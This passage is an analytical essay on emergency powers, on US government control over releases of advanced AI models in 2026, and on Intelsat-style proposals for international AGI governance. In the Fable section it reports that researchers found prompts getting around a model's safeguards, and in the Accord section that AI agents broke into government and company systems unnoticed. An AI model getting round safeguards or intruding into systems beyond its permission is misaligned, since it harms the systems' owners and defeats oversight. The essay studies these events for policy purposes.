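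The WHO gained lasting powers after one emergency and had its authority restricted after another. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it warned travellers away from affected places without clear authority to do so. Its members then revised the international health rules and made many of the new powers permanent. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 turned out milder than many people had feared, which gave critics a strong argument when they accused the WHO of overreacting. The backlash led to several restrictions on its authority.

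The two WHO cases may also be connected. In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier and more tempting to treat the next problem as an emergency. The rules adopted after SARS allowed the WHO's director-general to declare an international health emergency, a power first used for swine flu.

The same question arose in the European Union during the euro crisis. In 2010 the euro countries set up a temporary fund that lent to struggling governments on strict conditions, and two years later they opened a permanent fund that also attaches conditions to its loans. Supporters could point to a continuing danger, since several countries still could not borrow at affordable rates. But the creditor countries also had most of the money, so their power could explain the outcome about as well as the supporters'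 argument does.

The Security Council's list was eventually contained, at least for suspected members of Al-Qaida. This counts against the view that the strongest states always get their way, because the United States had been the list's main sponsor. It fits Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, since freezing someone's money for years without a hearing is hard to defend as proportionate. But the critics could also use EU courts to stop enforcement, so it is hard to tell how much they persuaded the Council and how much they forced it to act. The theory also needs a way to measure the strength of an argument before the outcome is known, because otherwise one can always conclude that the winners argued better.

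The Council's other large expansion of power, Resolution 1373 of September 2001, has met less resistance. It obliged all states to make financing terrorism a crime and is still in force. Vabulas (2020), reviewing *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, writes that the Council "essentially ruled by decree" and took on the role of a global legislator. Courts may also help explain the difference in resistance, because people whose bank accounts are frozen can sue, whereas the duty to pass laws falls on governments, which can quietly limit how far they comply.

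### Do emergencies damage democracy?

States have declared far more emergencies than international organizations have, so researchers can look for statistical patterns. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

*Autocratization by Decree* gives the best-known estimate of the danger, a 75 percent higher risk of democratic erosion during a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent for the same number of democracies and the same years, so the size of the increase seems to depend on choices in the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If 4 percent of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7 percent, and most democracies would get through an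 emergency intact.

The earlier title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A made-up example shows how strongly emergencies could be associated with democratic erosion even if they were only a symptom. Suppose researchers observe democracies for 1,000 country-years, 100 of which include a severe crisis. Democracy erodes in 12 percent of the crisis years and 4 percent of the calm ones, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare emergencies in 50 of the 100 crisis years and 50 of the 900 calm years.

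| | Crisis years | Calm years | Expected erosions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 50 | 50 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8.0% |
| No emergency | 50 | 850 | 6 + 34 = 40 | 4.4% |

In this example, erosion is 80 percent more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies have no effect on it. Comparing crisis years only with other crisis years would remove this difference. In practice, though, researchers have to measure how severe each crisis was, and the data leave out some of what makes a crisis dangerous to democracy, such as a leader's intentions.

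Emergency powers may not be the main way a threat harms democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers three ways terrorist attacks could lead to democratic decline: emergency powers, a growing security apparatus and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most, but stresses that there is little evidence for any of them. If so, a country could lose much of its democracy to a growing security apparatus without declaring an emergency.

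Counting declarations also misses governments that rule by decree without declaring an emergency. A 2026 comparative study by the Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The president also issued so many orders that, in the institute's view, they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The study dates Hungary's rapid democratic decline from 2010, a decade before the government's pandemic emergency, so the emergency can at most have sped up that decline.

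Natural disasters offer a somewhat cleaner test, because politicians cannot cause an earthquake. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) compared constitutions, nine in ten of which have explicit emergency provisions. The more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity, although one would expect a government with more power to save more lives.

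Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this result, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That would explain damage to rights better than deaths, unless the power grab distracts from the rescue. Countries with weak public services may also be more likely to write constitutions with a strong executive, so the weak services could account for the deaths. Presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, so concentrating power in one person may still help in some circumstances, as Hamilton argued.

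Their findings on how emergencies begin are more useful for anyone designing a council. Basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* adds that, among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, governments broke the law more often where the constitution allowed emergencies for more reasons. This is surprising because a government with more permitted reasons should have less need to break the rules. Long lists may be typical of countries whose governments already treat the constitution loosely. Even so, neither study suggests that wide discretion keeps governments within the law.

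## Who controlled powerful AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release new models. By July, the US government had made one company withdraw two models and had persuaded another to hold back a third. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies need the government's permission in practice even though no law requires it.

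No shared oversight body had a say over releases before these events, so none lost power. Power moved between a few rival companies and one government. Not all of it moved towards the government, since an agreement in September left the companies to check their own models.

| Step in 2026 | Stated threat | Legal basis | Who could review it | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: order on voluntary early access | Cyberattacks that use advanced AI | The president's general authority | Nobody gained a right to sue over it | How officials decide which models count |
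| 12 June: export controls on two Anthropic models | Foreign misuse, after a researcher's report of a way around the safeguards | Export control law | Courts, on limited grounds | The letter, until the press published it, and most of the evidence |
| 26 June: limits on GPT-5.6 | Foreign misuse of advanced models | None, only a request | Nobody outside the talks | What OpenAI had to do to end the limits |
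| 29 September: White House Accord | AI agents that break into other people's systems | None, a voluntary promise | Each company's board | Auditors' reports, unless a company publishes them |
| 3 December: deadlines under the Accord | The same | None | A White House task force, without penalties | The same |

### The June order

The policy began with an announcement by Anthropic in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a system with four parts:

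1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on a classified test of hacking ability.
2. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered.
3. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.
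4. They choose those partners together with the government.

The order states that nothing in one of its sections authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so an agency whose powers already allow it to block a model could still do so.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would create a new target for attackers. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding the ordinary rulemaking process. It was published on 8 June, four days before the government showed how broad that discretion was.

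### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export license for any foreign national to use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the threat.

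Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described what had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

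If so, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its product back on the market, and officials could reasonably have worried that similar prompts would give access to more dangerous abilities.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said nobody had shown it a harmful result obtained by getting around the safeguards.

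Few people had to agree to the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licenses, but the bureau can send a letter like this one without their approval. Arbitrum's council needed nine signatures to freeze one account, whereas a single department cut off a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

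Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The shutdown may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a single dangerous flaw, but this assessment makes the lack of an explanation more important.

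### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but had never issued one this broad.

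Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let outside lawyers examine its reasoning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reasoning weak in several places. The department cited a rule that covers military and intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet it restricted foreign nationals of every country. It did not explain which military or intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

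A more basic question is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers back without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. The rules for foreigners in the US also exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

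The government could reply that people can copy a model through distillation, in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay still calls it a stretch to treat ordinary use as a release, since the exemption for programs already allows a similar risk.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The government probably had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

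Such questions are hard to settle in court. The U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets the public comment on new rules and challenge agencies in court. People can probably still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but they lose the usual grounds for a challenge.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the case. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating, far faster than Yassin Kadi got off the UN sanctions list, but no judge had ruled on the government's power by then.

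### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day, although only approved partners could still use Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

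Lutnick's letter lists similar conditions, some of which cover future models as well as the two he had restricted. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The shutdown was temporary, but it left the government with more influence over Anthropic than it had before.

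Center for Data Innovation (2026) criticizes the settlement for taking place through private letters. Neither side published a standard for what had triggered the controls or what had satisfied the government, so the next company cannot tell what would get its model withdrawn. The center also warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness can lead to a recall. This seems a real risk, though a company that hides a serious flaw may face harsher treatment when somebody else finds it.

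### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's first concession. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the limits lasted twelve days.

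OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress argues that export controls now serve as an implicit threat behind every such request. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path set out in the June order. He said this after OpenAI had complied, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear, but it shows other companies what to expect.

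The framework was ready by early August. The June order had classified the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, so many observers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official said that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

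Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the rules. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies may see the details. A start-up outside the group would have to build its model without knowing the rules its largest competitors had helped to write.

In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had gone to court for information about the framework. In mid-October, Conner listed basic questions that still had no public answers, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing a model with other governments.

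### Were speed and secrecy necessary?

The government's case for speed is a modern version of Hamilton's argument for a single executive. Once a company has released a model, attackers can use it as easily as anyone else, and ordinary rulemaking can take months. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse the most advanced models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Kessler also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

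As a separate justification for secrecy, The Next Web suggests that skilled adversaries would learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it overlooks. It calls this the best argument available to the administration, which had not made it publicly. But officials could publish the general terms of a review and keep the contents of the tests secret.

The need to act quickly can justify delaying an explanation, but not withholding it permanently, as the European Court of Justice held in the Kadi case. With an AI model, some details might have to stay secret for longer because they would help others repeat the attack. The government could still publish its legal reasoning and the level of risk that justifies a shutdown.

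Critics worry most about who could benefit from unpublished rules. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. A president could also delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show how capture could happen without outsiders noticing.

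The threat was probably a real cause of the June letter, though the administration's feud with Anthropic may help explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. The letter followed a specific report about a model released three days earlier, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit a model. In February and March, the administration had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In a separate case over those actions, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

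The critics mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe models. War on the Rocks proposes an emergency law with written reasons and strict time limits. It also says Congress should set up a credible evaluator, because officials would need a way to judge when to use the power.

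### How the Accord left oversight to the companies

By September the most visible threat had become intrusions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator. An independent laboratory, Transluce, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

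The early access system was a poor defence against such incidents. It is meant to assess what a model could do in the wrong hands after release, but a company's own agents can cause harm while still being tested. Görgen cites a report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about weak monitoring during tests, months before the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

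On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

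The Accord encourages each company to control its models during training, to appoint a team that prevents unintended intrusions, and to hire an outside auditor that reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this committee is the company's own board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company, and concludes that the Accord gave authority to the same laboratories that had failed to contain their agents.

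He also describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a private standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents. Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government.

The White House task force on AI met the six companies on 3 December, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. They also set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, but companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's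 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

Görgen is right about the Accord, but it did not take away the Commerce Department's export powers. The government can still stop a release within hours, but it depends largely on the companies to learn what happens before one. An official who sees little of a company's internal work may block a model too late or block the wrong one. Outside auditors could reduce this risk if their findings reached someone who could act on them.

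### Can company boards act on what auditors find?

An audit that goes to a company's board is useful only if the board can overrule the managers. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that it can. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and he rejoined it in March 2024.

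In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors, but the events of 2023 suggest that its power also depends on whether employees and investors would accept its decision. That year, employees' threat to leave defeated the board that was supposed to supervise the company, whereas the Steem community's departure had weakened a takeover.

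Anthropic gives some of this power to people without a direct stake in its profits. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Through a shared company, the seven co-founders hold one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

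If the founders vote as a bloc through their company, the Nakamoto coefficient for those other decisions is 1. The trust is a check on the founders because it chooses most of the directors who would read an auditor's report. It is uncertain whether those directors would delay a profitable model, and amendments can change the trust's powers.

Both companies faced mainly commercial pressure. OpenAI's employees and investors had a valuable business to protect, and Anthropic's founders were preparing to admit outside shareholders. These cases show that control can concentrate around a company's leaders without a security threat, as it did around the founders of Bittensor.

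### The international bodies that had no vote

People outside the United States lost access to Fable and Mythos overnight, and some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". The letter covered even the staff of allied governments. Several international bodies were already working on AI, but none could approve or overturn the decision.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and excluded military uses from its remit. The panel can judge what the evidence shows, but it cannot decide whether a company may release a model. Its role in the events of 2026 was to describe them. Görgen links to one of its briefs, on the risks of AI agents, when discussing the intrusion at Hugging Face.

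The international network of government AI institutes is closer to the models. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024 to share research and develop common testing methods. It has no power to give orders to companies or governments. Two of its members took part in these events, but as national bodies. The British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and CAISI, the American one, tested them for the US government. Kessler told Congress that the United States makes its own independent assessments, so even a joint finding by the network would not have bound it.

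This arrangement also leaves the network dependent on others for access to models. If the unpublished framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner thinks possible, institutes outside the United States could lose the chance to test the most advanced American models before release. They could still study models that are already public, or Chinese models with downloadable weights.

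The Manchester Compact is so far only a British proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The proposal came five months after the shutdown of Fable and Mythos. A duty to disclose incidents would have been useful to Australia, which did not hear from OpenAI until September about an intrusion in June.

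## Intelsat and proposals for joint control of advanced AI

No international body had a vote when the US government forced two AI models off the market in 2026. But governments have shared control of a strategic technology before, through Intelsat, a consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States started with more than half the votes and gave up that majority within nine years. Forethought has proposed a similar body for AGI.

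### Why the US shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), their answer included a Moon landing and a global satellite network. The US was already ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped to reach developing countries before they turned to communism. It also feared that AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the US, would otherwise build a private network mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with a few directors chosen by the president, to build a network with other countries.

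Security pressure therefore helped divide control in this case. The US had the money and technology to build the satellites alone, but imposing a network on other countries would have spoiled the propaganda victory. Those countries also had to build or permit the ground stations that sent and received the signals.

The hurry limited who could bargain. The US kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because it feared Soviet delays and expected demands for one vote per country. European governments negotiated as a bloc, and the US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreement signed in August 1964 favoured the US, which in return promised to negotiate a permanent one later.

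### One decision under the 1964 rules

The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs and its votes. Negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic, but also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. Comsat, representing the US, had to pay 61 percent of an estimated $200 million and received 61 of the 100 votes. Forethought gives Comsat's share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex lists 61.0.

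If the members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the US, the largest member, could decide them with its own votes. But a quorum also required other members holding at least 8.5 votes, so the US could not hold a meeting by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. For some of these, including launches and the choice of satellite, the margin fell to 8.5 after sixty days without a decision.

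Suppose the US wanted a type of satellite that some of its allies opposed.

| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| US and UK | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| US, UK and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

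The European members could delay the decision for sixty days if they stayed united. After that, the three allies the US had brought into the talks had exactly enough votes to pass it. The UK, the second-largest member, was a tenth of a vote short of doing the same.

Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 percent of the votes between them, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83), and the Nakamoto coefficient would stay at 1. The coefficient understates the allies' influence, since the US still needed some of them for the most important decisions. But it also leaves out Comsat's second job as the network's manager. Comsat recommended which satellites to build, selected most contractors and signed the contracts, although the members had to approve any contract over $500,000.

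### How the American majority ended

The members hoped to have permanent rules in force by January 1970. The interim agreement had no expiry date, so the US kept its majority until the new rules took effect in February 1973. Forethought writes that American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, but had always expected to lose influence afterwards. They cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and thought their technological lead would shrink anyway.

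The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites. Votes on the board of governors mostly followed investment, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of them. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held.

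Suppose the board had twenty governors and the US held the maximum 40 percent of the votes. A proposal the US supported also needed the support of at least three other governors with a combined 26.7 percent. Without the US, the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes, but seventeen of them could still pass a proposal. The US therefore needed three allies to block a proposal, whereas under the 1964 rules it could block any decision alone. Separate meetings, in which each country had one vote, dealt with general policy and amendments.

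Comsat also lost its job as manager after a six-year transition. Its investment share continued to fall as other countries used the satellites more. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, put the share at 19 percent in 1996, still the largest of any member.

In *INTELSAT*, a mid-1980s defence of the organization, Pelton reports that its bodies made 95 percent of their decisions by consensus. This may reflect real agreement, but members who know they would lose a vote also have a reason to settle early.

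Pelton's account also describes a dispute that the voting rules could not settle. The US was preparing to approve private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and more than seventy countries sent letters or diplomatic notes expressing concern. The treaty required a member to consult the others before setting up a separate international system, but the others could only make recommendations. PanAmSat, an American company, began launching its own satellites in 1988.

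Competition from these satellites and from fibre-optic cables eventually ended Intelsat as an organization of governments. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), rivals complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax, while its managers thought that so many governments took too long to make decisions. Forethought adds that the US had less interest in the organization after the Cold War. In November 2000, all 144 member governments approved a plan to privatize it, as reported in SpaceRef's *Historic Assembly Says All Systems Go for 2001*. On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, in which Comsat received 21.8 percent of the shares.

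The US had influence over the terms of Intelsat's privatization beyond its votes. A 2000 US law made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatized. The European Commission warned that this might conflict with trade agreements, but no formal dispute followed. Intelsat had already decided to privatize in 1999, so the law probably affected the terms more than the decision.

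### Satellites and weapons

Forethought accepts that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did. Intelsat's members could keep most military technology out of the arrangement. They shared inventions from jointly funded work royalty-free, but the 1964 treaty made an exception for rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads, and armed forces built separate satellites for secret messages.

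Governments would find it hard to divide an AI model in this way, because the same weights could help a company write software or an army plan a cyberattack. In response, Forethought mainly proposes limiting full access to close allies, such as the Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. That would make secrets easier to share, but it would leave out China, and Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

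The US also depends more on other countries for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This dependence should let allies demand better terms than European governments got in 1964, though harder bargaining could slow the talks.

### A treaty for AGI

The 2025 report left membership, votes and enforcement open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes terms for all three in a draft treaty, which it describes as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make China more likely to join later.

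Members would stop training models that require 10²⁷ or more arithmetic operations, except within the project or with its approval. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

The US would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the US could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the US would have to persuade at least five of the other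 eight founders.

The second condition is essential, but the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the US would have at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to make every major decision alone. Allies would therefore need the treaty to require the founders' consent explicitly, or to measure the two-thirds against all shares, including those without votes.

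Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. The US could never lose such a vote, because the other members would have at most 48 percent.

Like Intelsat's first treaty, the draft is an interim agreement. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's 2025 report points out a risk in copying this feature. The US accepted a later loss of influence over satellites because it expected its lead to shrink, but a country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to renegotiate.

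### One project or several?

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to a purely American one, a UN-led one or regulated private companies. A project without serious rivals could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous stage. Government involvement could also make the model weights harder to steal than at a private company. But an international project would involve more people and countries than a purely American one, which could make security worse.

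This preference is in some tension with Forethought's own 2024 paper, which concluded that merging Western projects was probably bad on balance. The two positions can be consistent if a treaty would limit the merged project better than a single government would. But the 2026 proposal still lists concentration of power among its main concerns.

Critics of a single project share the 2024 paper's concern about the loss of competition and outside scrutiny, and they worry about how so much power would affect the people who hold it. Staff might hide bad news from the project's leaders, and the project would attract people who want power. Even well-meaning leaders would have a reason to put off sharing control, since keeping it leaves all their options open, and everyone else would still depend on their goodwill.

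Several projects could keep one another in check, but they could also collude, or neglect safety to keep up. As a compromise, one project could train the models and license them to many companies, but it could then withdraw the licences.

Intelsat offers some evidence that outside competition matters. Pelton writes that its charges, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to about a twentieth of their 1965 level, and he names competition from undersea cables as one of the pressures on Intelsat. Better technology must explain much of the fall. An AGI project that had persuaded its members to ban rival models would face no such competition.

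An international coalition partly addresses the critics' concerns, because each government has a reason to stop the others from taking over. But this check works only if the other members can still act against the strongest one after the project succeeds.

### Many overlapping institutions

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. Many such arrangements failed. In those that lasted, the people who used the resource also governed it, and they noticed violations during their ordinary work. They usually had several ways of monitoring and enforcing the rules, so one failure did not bring down the whole system.

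Lasting arrangements could also have several levels. In eastern Spain, local farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral settles disputes between communities.

The Cosmos Institute would give most decisions about the use of AI to bodies with relevant knowledge. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public buyer could reject products that fail a professional standard. An AI company would then have to satisfy many institutions, which is harder than capturing one regulator.

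The comparison with Ostrom's cases is imperfect. Fishers lose their living if they ruin the fishery, so they have a reason to set sensible limits. A profession that judges whether AI can do its work may also want to protect its jobs, and could reject a safe tool for that reason.

The Cosmos Institute concedes that states must coordinate to secure the weights of the most advanced models and to limit dangerous capabilities. It also accepts that checks on use cannot stop a handful of companies from controlling the most powerful models. Its proposal is therefore compatible with a treaty. Hospitals and insurers could govern how people use a model while governments decide who may hold the weights.

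### Locks that need several keys

Forethought would back its treaty with technical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

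One way to build such a lock is to encrypt the weights with a secret key and split the key by means of a polynomial:

1. The project chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key. It uses arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number.
2. It gives each of the nine founders the polynomial's value at a different point.
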